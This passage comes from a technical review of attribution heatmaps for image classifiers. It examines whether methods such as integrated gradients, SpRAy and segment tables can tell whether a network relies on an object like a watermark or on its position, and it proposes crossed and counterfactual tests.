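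Pair scores are not a test for position, however. The rule $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) - 2$ gives $A$ a score of 2 and $B$ −2 on either side, so it is an object rule, yet its pixels do not interact. The rule $2\max(|x_1|, |x_2|) - 2\max(|x_3|, |x_4|)$ depends only on the side, but for $A$ on the left the interaction of pixels 1 and 2 is −2, because either pixel alone is enough. An interaction shows that the network combines pixels, which both object rules and position rules can do.

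The amount of computation is another obstacle, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Grouping the pixels into 20 superpixels leaves only 190 pairs, but a small watermark may fall into a single superpixel, and the results would not show the interactions between its parts.

If the auditor moves the object and draws a second map, integrated gradients does distinguish the two rules. For $A$ on the right, it gives $(0, 0, -1, -1)$ under $P$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ under $O$. But this requires running the network on the moved image, and the score alone, −2 under $P$ or 2 under $O$, already shows which rule the network uses. The map adds nothing, and it can even obscure the difference. A method that takes absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did with gradients, gives the two rules identical maps for the moved image as well.

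### The impossibility theorems

The four-pixel example is a small case of a more general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat the reading of an attribution map as a hypothesis test, in which someone looks at the map and decides whether the model behaves in a certain way. They prove that such a test can do no better than random guessing under three conditions:

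- The attribution method is complete (its scores add up to the image's score minus the baseline's).
- The method is linear, so the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

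The example shows what "no better than random guessing" means. Suppose an auditor looks at the map for $A$ on the left and answers "position rule" with probability $p$. The map is the same under both rules, so $p$ is too. The auditor is right with probability $p$ if the network uses $P$, and with probability $1-p$ if it uses $O$. Studying the map more closely changes $p$, but the two probabilities still add up to 1, as they would if the auditor ignored the map and tossed a coin.

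The theorem shows what can happen, but it doesn't show that every map of every trained network is useless, and it doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as occlusion. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the problem also appears in neural networks trained on real data. One practical question they consider is whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. They argue that once someone has stated such a question precisely, it is better to query the model directly and repeatedly, and they prove that this simple approach can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients. The crossed test is a direct query of this kind.

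*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for attribution that holds even for very simple functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. The paper proposes scoring whole groups of features instead. This helps show which pixels belong together, but it does not separate an object rule from a position rule. In the four-pixel example, the group of pixels 1 and 2 has a score of 2 under both rules.

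Replacing the pixels with two features, "object" and "position", and using an attribution method to rank them doesn't obviously help either. If the training data always pair the two, each predicts the other perfectly, which makes them collinear. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that ranking such a pair amounts to a coin flip. Their paper is a preprint, but they checked its theorems with Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs.

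### A network that ignores the central object

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment that comes close to the question of object and position without settling it. They wanted to show that a network may ignore features its designers expected it to use. Their training set had only two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network labelled both images correctly.

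They then made two versions of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. The network still labelled 100% of the images with edge objects correctly, but only 50% of those with central objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it relied on the edge objects and completely ignored the central ones. With two test images, 50% means the network gave both central objects the same label. This fits their conclusion, though the central objects could still have affected the scores without changing a label.

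The conclusion does not establish what the network used at the edge. The rectangle was always at the top left and the round object always at the lower right, so the network could have used shape or position. It could also have used size. Zhang and colleagues do not separate these possibilities, and their purpose did not require it. Two more test images, a rectangle at the lower right and a round object at the top left, would have helped. They found the ignored objects by editing images, not by looking at a heatmap.

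Because a trained network may not work as its designers expect, the researchers then set a network's weights by hand. This network counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common colour, so the pixels that matter in each image are known exactly. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well different attribution maps matched those pixels. This score combines the share of the heat that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the heat covers. A method failed if it scored below 0.5.

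A small change in baseline determined whether integrated gradients passed. It passed with the images' dark grey background colour, (20, 20, 20), as its baseline but failed with black, the usual default. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got wrong whether they raised or lowered the score. Such sign errors are a serious problem for anyone comparing maps to learn about position, because in the four-pixel example the maps of the moved object differed only in sign.

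Even a map with a perfect F1 score would not show which rule the network uses. The colour-counting network ignores position, but if all the coloured pixels were on the left, a network that counted only those on the left would depend on the same pixels, and the correct map would be the same for both. So an attribution method can be completely faithful, marking exactly the pixels that affect the output, and still not reveal whether their position matters.

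Another common way to check maps is to add or remove pixels in order of their heat and track the network's score. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making their network behave unpredictably when given colours that were not in its training data, as real networks often do. This change reduced the correlation between the true ranking of attribution methods and the ranking from one such check, called insertion, from 0.42 to 0.02, because the check was then mostly measuring how the network reacts to strange images.

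### Heat on a watermark that carries no information

Recent experiments give reason to doubt even the assumption we have made so far, that heat on an object means the network uses that object. The doubt applies at least if "uses" means that the object helps the network choose the label.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. They made three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent white watermark appeared in a fixed place near the top of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of the dog photographs and half of the cat photographs, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained five networks on each of five random splits.

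The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a random dog photograph gets a higher score for "dog" than a random cat photograph. These networks' AUROC was 92.3% on test data with the same pairing and 79.0% when the watermark appeared on half the photographs in each class. The networks trained on the second version scored between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three kinds of test data, so the watermark hardly affected their performance.

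If heat marked information that the network had learned to use, there should be much more of it on the watermark in the first group. To check, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A value of 2 means that these pixels received twice the average. They used absolute values and calculated the ratio for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. For photographs of cats, integrated gradients gave these means:

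| Watermark in the training data | Test photograph with watermark | Same photograph without it |
|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| On half of each | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| None | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The maps highlighted the watermark in every case, and most strongly for networks that had never seen one. The other four methods, including two versions of LRP, showed the same overall pattern. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2–3% in the comparison of the first two groups. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, gave a ratio of 1.79 for watermarked cats.

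They then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The photographs show the same thing under either encoding, and the networks performed about equally well. But LRP-ε, one of the two versions of LRP, now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's value, so it tends to give bright pixels more importance under one encoding and less under the other.

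Clark and colleagues conclude that the heat depends far more on how much something stands out than on what the network has learned. Part of their results has a milder reading, because a watermark can affect a network's score without carrying any information about the label, for instance by covering fur that the network relies on. The networks trained without watermarks did get worse when tested on images with them, falling from 89.8% on clean photographs to 84.7% on data from the first version, so the heat on the watermark may be partly correct for these networks. Even then, an auditor can't tell from the heat whether the network has learned a shortcut or the watermark is merely in the way. The results with inverted colours are harder to explain this way.

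The study also contains the closest thing to a direct comparison of object and position. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the watermark in a random place in each photograph. A network that relies on such a watermark has to find it wherever it is, while a network trained with a fixed watermark could rely on either the watermark or its position. The results were similar. Networks that had learned the shortcut had an AUROC of 91.8% with the usual pairing, compared with 92.3% for the fixed watermark, and the ratios for the watermarked area were also close. Nobody moved the watermark to find out which rule the networks trained on the fixed one had learned, so this doesn't prove that the two rules produce the same heat, but an auditor would have had little evidence to tell them apart.

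Photographs without the watermark provided no useful further clue. When the watermark is always in the same place, its absence there is evidence for "cat", so a network that relies on that place might give it extra importance even when it is empty. But the five methods assigned the empty area only 1.00 to 1.17 times the average importance in networks that had learned the shortcut from a fixed watermark, compared with 1.13 to 1.24 times in networks that had never seen a watermark.

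These results come from a small convolutional network, with every attribution method at its default settings. Results might be better with other networks or better-tuned methods, though an auditor would not know that in advance. Clark and colleagues also did not measure the attribution on the animals, which could have been higher than on the watermark in some photographs.

### Shortcuts that the auditor does not know about

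In Clark's experiment, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who have no particular shortcut in mind. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

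To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to the class. A network counted as "spurious" if more than 85% switched and as "normal" if fewer than 10% did. This is a good test of whether the tag matters, but it adds the tag just as in the training data, so it cannot show whether a different object in the same place would have the same effect.

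They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the signal. Their measure of similarity, SSIM, compares the visual structure of two pictures and is 1 when they are identical. For the tag, maps from integrated gradients had these similarities to the ideal map:

| Task | Networks that relied on the tag | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47 | 0.41 |
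| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The attribution maps highlighted the tag almost as clearly for dog-breed networks that ignored it as for those that relied on it. With plain gradients, the score was higher for the networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for those that relied on it (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded, wrongly, that a network relied on it. The blurred background caused the opposite problem, since none of the methods reliably showed when a network depended on it.

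Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and some were warned that it might rely on a spurious signal. For classifiers that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who saw heatmaps, whether or not they had been warned. The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median rating was 2 only among participants who had both the warning and a method that tests for named concepts.

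Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores in this study are hard to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps for simple pictures of hearts and ovals, with a stripe as the shortcut. Ideal heatmaps had a similarity of 1.000 to the correct answer, but pure noise still reached 0.965. The ideal maps of spurious and normal networks also scored as 99% similar, although they often marked completely different things. These results cast doubt on Adebayo and colleagues' exact numbers, but not on their study with people.

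Cardozo and colleagues proposed measuring how much information the explanations contain. Their shortcuts were a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, and noise over the whole image. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which group a network belonged to, and tested it on 60 networks it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

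For heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on flat shapes and 99–100% on pictures of three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well with images that contained no shortcut and came from a class unrelated to the shortcut. People could see no sign of a shortcut in these heatmaps. So attribution maps can hold much more information about a network than an auditor notices.

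That information is hard to use in practice. The classifier had learned from 140 networks whose reliance on the shortcut was already known, but an auditor usually has one network and no such examples. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the object from the effect of its position, because the square was always in the top left corner and the stripe always in the same column.

The same design could separate them. Researchers would train 100 networks to respond to the square wherever it is and 100 to respond to anything in the top left corner, then give the classifier only heatmaps of images with the square in that corner. Its accuracy would measure how much single maps reveal about which kind of rule a network uses. For the two rules in the four-pixel example, it would stay at 50% on the training images. For trained networks it could well be higher, but Cardozo and colleagues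 did not make this comparison.

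## Summarising many attribution maps by position or by object name

Even if one attribution map cannot show whether a network relies on an object or on its position, many maps together might reveal a pattern. Combining maps also spares auditors from studying each one, which few would do for all 9,963 photographs in the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC. Checking only a few maps can miss a shortcut. If the shortcut affects 5% of the images, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

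Summarising many attribution maps requires a key, a rule for matching parts of one map to parts of another. A position key matches regions in the same place, such as the lower left corner, whatever they contain, while a name key matches regions with the same object name, such as "watermark", wherever they appear.

The simplest way to summarise attribution maps by position is to average them. If a watermark appears equally often in each of the four corners, each corner of the average map gets only a quarter of the watermark's attribution. Hinns and Martens object to averaging for this reason. Summarising by object name puts all of that attribution in one row of a table, but the row doesn't show where the watermarks were.

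### SpRAy and the horse watermark

The best-known method for combining maps uses position. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts maps into groups of similar ones instead of averaging them all. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions.) The method works as follows:

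1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape, which speeds up the later steps.
3. Build a neighbour graph, in which each map is a point with links to the maps most similar to it.
4. Cut the graph into clusters that have many links inside them and few between them.
5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

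Steps 3 and 4 together make up spectral clustering. If $W$ is the table of link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each point's total link strength, the graph's Laplacian matrix is $L = D - W$. This matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has disconnected pieces. In real data, a few weak links usually connect the pieces, so these eigenvalues are small but not all zero. A large jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue, for example, suggests four clusters.

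Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that collects statistics about small image features and adds them up with learned weights. The classifier was nearly as good at recognising horses as a deep neural network. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with horses above those without, was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for the network. SpRAy found four groups among the horse images. The heat was on a horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another, and on a copyright watermark in the other two. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this watermark, either at the bottom or in the lower left corner.

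The researchers had already seen the watermark in individual heatmaps, so SpRAy recovered a known shortcut. They tested this shortcut by removing the watermark from horse photographs. The classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, and in one example it no longer recognised the horse. In that example's heatmap, the heat on the watermark disappeared while the rest stayed the same. Removing the watermark hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers added the watermark to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

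These edits show that the watermark mattered to the Fisher vector classifier, which its heatmaps could not show. But the edits did not vary the mark and its position separately, so they leave open whether the classifier relied on the mark itself or on where it appeared.

The classifier's design makes both kinds of rule possible. According to the preprint of the same paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the classifier collects its statistics separately from eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. Apart from a normalisation step, its score is

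$$f(x) = b + \sum_{a=1}^{8} w_a \cdot \phi_a(x),$$

where $\phi_a(x)$ is the list of statistics for area $a$, $w_a$ contains the weights for that area and $b$ is a constant. If the classifier recognises the watermark through the weights for the whole image, moving it to the upper right should change little. If it relies on the weights for the lower left quarter, the same move removes the effect. The training photographs reward both solutions. The preprint suggests that the division into areas encouraged the classifier to rely on background, such as water at the bottom of boat photographs and sky in the top quarters of aeroplane photographs.

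One watermark produced two clusters, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape, which suggests a weakness in SpRAy. The split probably occurs because step 2 resizes all maps to the same shape. A watermark 120 pixels wide takes up a quarter of the width of a landscape photograph of 480 by 360 pixels, but a third of the width of a portrait photograph of 360 by 480. After resizing, the watermark's heat therefore covers different cells in the two formats.

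In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with new software and found several outlying clusters of horse images. Each cluster showed a slightly different version of a copyright notice.

### Why the clusters follow position

A simple calculation shows how strongly position affects the clusters. Suppose that all the heat in a map lies on one object, and scale every map so that its squared values add up to 1. The overlap of two maps $a$ and $b$ is the sum of the products of their values, $a \cdot b$, and the distance between them is

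$$\|a - b\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\,(a \cdot b)}.$$

Maps of objects in different corners share no hot pixels, so their overlap is 0. Maps of different objects in the same corner usually share some. If each object consists of five equally hot pixels and three of these coincide, the overlap is 0.6.

| Two maps | Overlap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, same corner | 1 | 0 |
| Different objects, same corner | 0.6 | 0.89 |
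| Same object, different corners | 0 | 1.41 |
| Different objects, different corners | 0 | 1.41 |

Two different objects in the same corner are closer together than two copies of the same object in different corners. The last two rows are also identical, so when objects are in different corners, the distance does not depend on whether they are the same.

Suppose there are 100 images for each corner and the graph links every map to its ten nearest neighbours. A map's ten neighbours are all in its own corner, because every map there is closer than 1.41. The graph therefore has no links between corners, and the clusters follow position. With more clusters, the method might separate watermarks from logos within each corner, but it would still not group watermarks from different corners together.

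Clustering attribution maps by position leads to two errors. It splits a shortcut into several clusters when the object's position varies between images, and it can merge different objects in the same place into one cluster. Splitting makes rare shortcuts harder to notice. For example, a watermark on 20% of the images, spread evenly over the four corners, produces four clusters, each with 5% of the images. Merging can make a logo and a date stamp in the same corner look like a single strategy, even if the network learned to respond to each separately.

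Shrinking the maps makes splitting less likely but merging more likely. If a watermark moves by a few pixels, it often stays in the same cell of the smaller map, so the distance barely changes. But if a logo and a date stamp both fit into the same cell, their scaled maps become identical and the distance between them falls from 0.89 to 0.

Real maps also have heat elsewhere, which reduces the distances without changing their order. If half of each map's squared length comes from an identical patch of heat on a horse in the middle, maps with watermarks in different corners are 1.00 apart, and maps with different objects in the same corner are 0.63 apart.

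### Digits in four corners

The most direct published illustration comes from Hinns and Martens, who placed handwritten MNIST digits in four corners of an image and applied SpRAy. They plotted the results with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. Each point is an image, coloured by the corner its digit was in. They report that position outweighed the shape of the digit, and conclude that SpRAy depends on shortcuts appearing in consistent positions.

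The calculation above predicts this result, but the plot is limited evidence. Hinns and Martens do not measure how well the clusters match the corners or the digits. They could have used the adjusted Rand index, for example, which is 1 when two groupings of the same images agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The plot also does not show whether the digits form smaller groups within each corner, because its colours mark only the corners.

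More importantly, the plot provides no evidence about which rule the classifier used. Hinns and Martens do not describe the classifier or test whether moving a digit changed its output. A classifier that ignored position completely would produce the same clusters:

1. It recognises a 3 from the same strokes in every corner.
2. Its heat lies on those strokes, so the heat moves when the 3 moves.
3. The maps of a 3 in two corners therefore do not overlap, and their distance is 1.41.

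A classifier that used only the corner could also produce these clusters. The clusters show where attribution was high, which here depends mainly on where Hinns and Martens put the digits.

A useful control would be to cluster the original images in the same way. If the images form the same four groups as their heatmaps, the groups may have nothing to do with the classifier. A stronger experiment would train one classifier to name the digit and another to name the corner, then apply SpRAy to both. If both sets of maps formed four clusters, one for each corner, an auditor could not tell from the clusters whether a classifier relied on the object or its position.

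### What SpRAy can still do

A person can still find a shortcut that is split into several clusters, because they look at the clusters afterwards. When Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis, they opened several clusters and saw a copyright notice in every one. A person can also notice that a merged cluster contains both logos and date stamps. This takes extra work, and some clusters may be too small to attract attention.

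Another advantage of a position key over names is that the auditor doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. SpRAy found a second shortcut in the Lapuschkin and colleagues study, this time in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the gaps around rectangular photographs by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. Changing how they filled the gaps strongly affected the network's output. The strips were always at the edge, which suits a method that compares positions, and a list of object names is unlikely to have included "padding".

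Anders and colleagues also tested SpRAy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes and added a 2-by-2-pixel grey box to half the training images of one class. In the test images, they put the box on the other class instead. The networks trained with the box were consistently less accurate than networks trained on clean images, which shows that they had learned to rely on it. For some pairs of classes, the SpRAy clusters were also considerably easier to separate with a straight boundary, but this difference was less consistent than the drop in accuracy. The box was always in the top left corner, so the experiment does not show how SpRAy handles a shortcut whose position varies.

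The more fundamental reply is that spectral clustering doesn't have to use maps of pixels. It can use the relevance that LRP gives to units inside the network. Let $R^k_{ij}$ be the relevance at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. An auditor can add up each feature map,

$$z_k = \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij},$$

and cluster the resulting lists of numbers instead of the heatmaps. If a network responds to a watermark in the same way everywhere, watermarks in two corners give the same list. Their distance falls from 1.41 to 0, and they end up in the same cluster. A logo in the watermark's corner can have a different list, because other feature maps may respond to it.

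This would correct both errors in an ideal network, but the experiments on global pooling showed that some feature maps in real networks respond mainly to certain positions, so the clusters may still follow the corners. Such clusters would at least reflect a property of the network, though not necessarily its decision rule. Methods that assign relevance to concepts such as "watermark" develop this idea further.

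### Averaging heat over named segments

The alternative is to summarise the original heatmaps by object. The preprint of the SpRAy paper already contains a basic version, which uses the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in PASCAL VOC. For each image, it divides the average positive relevance outside the object's box by the average inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance outside the box}}{\text{average positive relevance inside the box}}.$$

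An auditor can compare the ratio across photographs even if the horse is on the left in one and on the right in another. In general, it was much lower for the neural network than for the Fisher vector classifier, so the network's heat was more often on the object. The exceptions included chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together. But the ratio treats watermarks, grass and hurdles all as "outside", so it does not show which of them matters.

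Global Saliency (Pfau and colleagues, 2019) instead averages the heat over one segment the auditor chooses, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that the result is hard to interpret without a comparison. An average of 15 for ink marks means little until the auditor knows the average for the skin lesion, or for ink marks with another model.

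Their own method, Segment Attribution Tables, includes many segments at once. If segment $i$ has $Z_i$ pixels and pixel $p$ has attribution $A_p$, the segment's average is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{p \in i} A_p.$$

The method ranks the segments in each image by the absolute value of this average, with rank 1 for the largest. It then combines the results for segments with the same name across all images. It does not need edited images, unlike the same researchers' Counterfactual Frequency tables, which count how often editing a segment changes the label.

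The heat of a segment that appears in only a few images can be averaged in two ways. "Relative" aggregation averages over the images that contain the segment, while "absolute" aggregation averages over all images and counts the heat as zero where the segment is missing. In one example, the relative averages were 0.0135 for watermarks, 0.0051 for manes and 0.0013 for hooves. If only one image in ten had a watermark, the absolute average for watermarks would be 0.00135, about the same as for hooves if every image showed them. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut therefore needs both the relative average and the number of images used to calculate it.

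Hinns and Martens tested the tables on photographs of horses and zebras. They added a watermark to zebra photographs, in a random corner each time, and varied its text but not its colour or size. They trained a separate network for each proportion of watermarked zebra photographs. For testing, they used one set of photographs without watermarks and one with watermarks on the zebra photographs. They used the segmenter to look for 12 named parts, including eyes, mane and watermark.

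The tables gave a clear signal once about 15% of the zebras in the training data had a watermark, but the gap between the networks' accuracy on the two test sets stayed small for longer. At 25%, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3, while the gap was still only 3.6 percentage points. At higher shares, the rank improved to about 1.5 and the gap grew to 50 points. A network with a 50-point gap had learned only the watermark and labelled every zebra without one as a horse.

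This is good evidence that a name key can find a shortcut that moves between corners, and can do so before it has much effect on accuracy. It also reduces one worry from the experiment with cats and dogs, where the maps highlighted conspicuous watermarks whatever the networks had learned. Here, the test photographs stayed the same, and the watermark's rank improved as it became more common in training. But Hinns and Martens trained only one network for each share and used one version of LRP in this experiment, so it is hard to know how much the ranks would vary.

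The segmenter also received the name "watermark" in advance. An auditor who did not suspect a watermark might have left it off the list, and its heat would have had no row of its own. Problems can also arise when the segmenter misses or misnames an expected segment. Hinns and Martens compared six attribution methods on photographs of Chihuahuas and found that the rankings largely agreed, but they warn that this agreement can be misleading. They used absolute aggregation, which puts missing segments last, so segments that the segmenter often finds tend to rank high with every method.

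### A table with both names and positions

A row for "watermark" does not show whether the network would respond to something else in the same corner. Suppose 90% of the watermarks in a test set are in the lower left corner. A network with an object rule might give every watermark an average heat of 0.010. A network with a position rule might give 0.010 to those in the lower left and zero to the others, for an average of 0.009. An auditor who saw only the two averages would have little reason to suspect different rules.

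Segment Attribution Tables already record the position of each segment, for example "top left", but Hinns and Martens do not break down the heat by position in their results. An auditor could do so. If heat faithfully marked the evidence that each network used, the three kinds of rule would give these patterns:

| Rule | Watermark, lower left | Watermark, elsewhere | Other bright object, lower left |
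|---|---|---|---|
| Object rule ("a watermark anywhere") | High | High | Low |
| Position rule ("anything bright in the lower left") | High | Low | High |
| Mixed rule ("a watermark, but only in the lower left") | High | Low | Low |

A summary by name combines the first two columns, and a summary by position combines the first and the third. An auditor who keeps both labels gets something close to a crossed test without editing any images.

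The comparison only works if the images contain all these combinations. When every watermark is in the lower left and nothing else bright appears there, the second and third columns are empty, and adding a position label to the table does not fill them. The columns can also differ for other reasons, such as the background or the type of photograph, because nobody assigned objects to positions at random. Measuring changes in the score is therefore still the better test.

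In the zebra experiment, the watermark appeared in random corners, so the networks that recognised nearly every watermarked zebra cannot have relied on a rule that works in only one corner. They could still have learned a rule such as "writing of this colour in any corner". The watermark was never in the middle of a photograph, so the data did not train the networks to respond to it or ignore it there.

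### When position stands for a body part

In some collections, a position almost always contains the same thing. For example, if software has aligned a set of brain scans, a given region contains the same part of the brain in every scan. "Region 12" can then work as a name, and summarising by position doesn't cause the errors it causes for watermarks that appear in different places.

OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, compares the audited model's ranking of regions with the rankings of two other models. It divides every image in a collection into the same regions, which can be square blocks, superpixels based on the average edges of all the images, or parts from an anatomical atlas. It then takes each region's median rank across all the test images.

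It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are after allowing for a third. If $\rho_{AS}$ is the correlation between the audited model and the model that predicts sex, and $B$ is the model trained on balanced data, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{AS \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AS} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{AB}^2)(1 - \rho_{SB}^2)}}.$$

For example, if $\rho_{AS}$ is 0.8 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the result is 0.73, so most of the similarity between the audited model and the sex predictor remains after allowing for the balanced model.

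Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks in which the training data closely linked the label to sex: hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85–0.97 for faces, 0.76–0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. The correlations fell when the researchers weakened this link.

They state that the images must be roughly aligned, and their three collections meet this condition to different degrees:

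- **Brain scans:** The researchers aligned the scans to an atlas of 95 regions and applied the same transformations to the heatmaps. This is the strongest case, because each region has an anatomical meaning.
- **Faces:** They cropped the photographs to the centre of the face. Eyes and mouths should therefore be in similar places, although people turn their heads and their hair varies.
- **Chest X-rays:** They used only frontal images taken from front to back and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels, but they do not describe a step that aligned the patients' bodies. If an X-ray is 35 centimetres wide, a block of 16 pixels covers 2.5 centimetres, so a small difference in posture or body size can move an organ into the next block.

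The results for X-rays hardly depended on the type or size of the regions. With one network, the partial correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 for two block sizes and two sets of superpixels. This suggests that small misalignments did not matter much for this shortcut. Achara and colleagues think that the signs of sex in these images may be spread over a large area, partly because of the shadow of breast tissue. A broad pattern would be less sensitive to small shifts than a small mark would be.

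Aligning brain scans matches their regions but does not show whether a network relies on an object or a position. If the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is always in the same place, a network that recognises its shape and one that measures the brightness at that place can produce the same ranking of regions. The difference would matter if a hospital later supplied scans with the brain in another position.

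Aligning the body also does not align objects separate from it. A metal token on a chest X-ray can be in any corner, and the median makes it especially easy to miss. Suppose every X-ray has a token, each corner is equally common, and the network always gives the token's block the highest rank. Each corner block then ranks first in only a quarter of the images. Its median rank comes from the other three quarters, where the token is elsewhere, so all four corners can look unimportant even though the network responds to the token every time.

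## Counterfactual explanations that remove, replace or move an object

Heatmaps, however many an auditor combines, are about photographs as they are. A counterfactual explanation is about a photograph that someone has changed, and what it reveals depends on the change. Take the horse photograph with the watermark in the lower left corner, and suppose the network would label it "zebra" without whatever it responds to there. The auditor can try three edits:

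- remove the watermark by painting grass over it;
- substitute a logo of about the same size and brightness in the same corner;
- relocate the watermark to the upper right and fill the lower left corner with grass.

If the network doesn't react to traces of the editing itself, which the controls for pasted objects are meant to check, four possible rules give these labels:

| Rule for "horse" | Removal | Substitution | Relocation |
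|---|---|---|---|
| Object rule ("a watermark anywhere") | zebra | zebra | horse |
| Position rule ("anything bright in the lower left") | zebra | horse | zebra |
| Mixed rule ("a watermark, but only in the lower left") | zebra | zebra | zebra |
| Mixed rule ("a watermark anywhere, or anything bright in the lower left") | zebra | horse | horse |

Removing the watermark changes the label under all four rules, so it proves that the watermark matters in this photograph but not which rule the model follows. Replacing the watermark with another object tests whether its identity matters, and moving it tests whether its position matters. As in the crossed test, the auditor needs both results, because either one alone fits two of the four rules.

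The best sign of an object rule is that the label stays "horse" when the watermark moves, but a counterfactual search discards edits that leave the label unchanged. The auditor therefore has to record the edits that failed to change the label as well as those that changed it. Otherwise, if the results include no relocation, readers can't tell whether moving the watermark had no effect or nobody tried it.

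Scores help here too. Relocation amounts to removing the object from one place and adding it in another, so the total change splits into two parts:

$$f(\text{moved}) - f(\text{original}) = \big[f(\text{removed}) - f(\text{original})\big] + \big[f(\text{moved}) - f(\text{removed})\big].$$

Suppose the original photograph scores 2, where a positive score means "horse", and removing the watermark lowers the score to −2. If the score returns to 2 with the watermark in the upper right, position made no difference. If it stays at −2, the watermark has no effect there. If it rises to 1, the label is "horse" again, but the score has regained only three of the four points it lost, so position matters somewhat. An auditor who already has the images without the watermark needs only one more image per photograph for this test.

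### Counting label changes by segment name

The Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) tables of Hinns and Martens summarise such edits over a whole collection. For a segment name $l$, such as "watermark", the count of label changes is

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x} \mathbf{1}\big(\mathrm{label}(S_x^j) = l \ \text{ and } \ g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\big).$$

Here $i_x$ is one of $n$ images, $c_x$ is its original label, and $S_x^j$ is one of its $m_x$ segments. The classifier's label after the edit is $g(i_x, S_x^j)$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include position or specify the edit, so the same table can summarise removals or substitutions, which support different conclusions.

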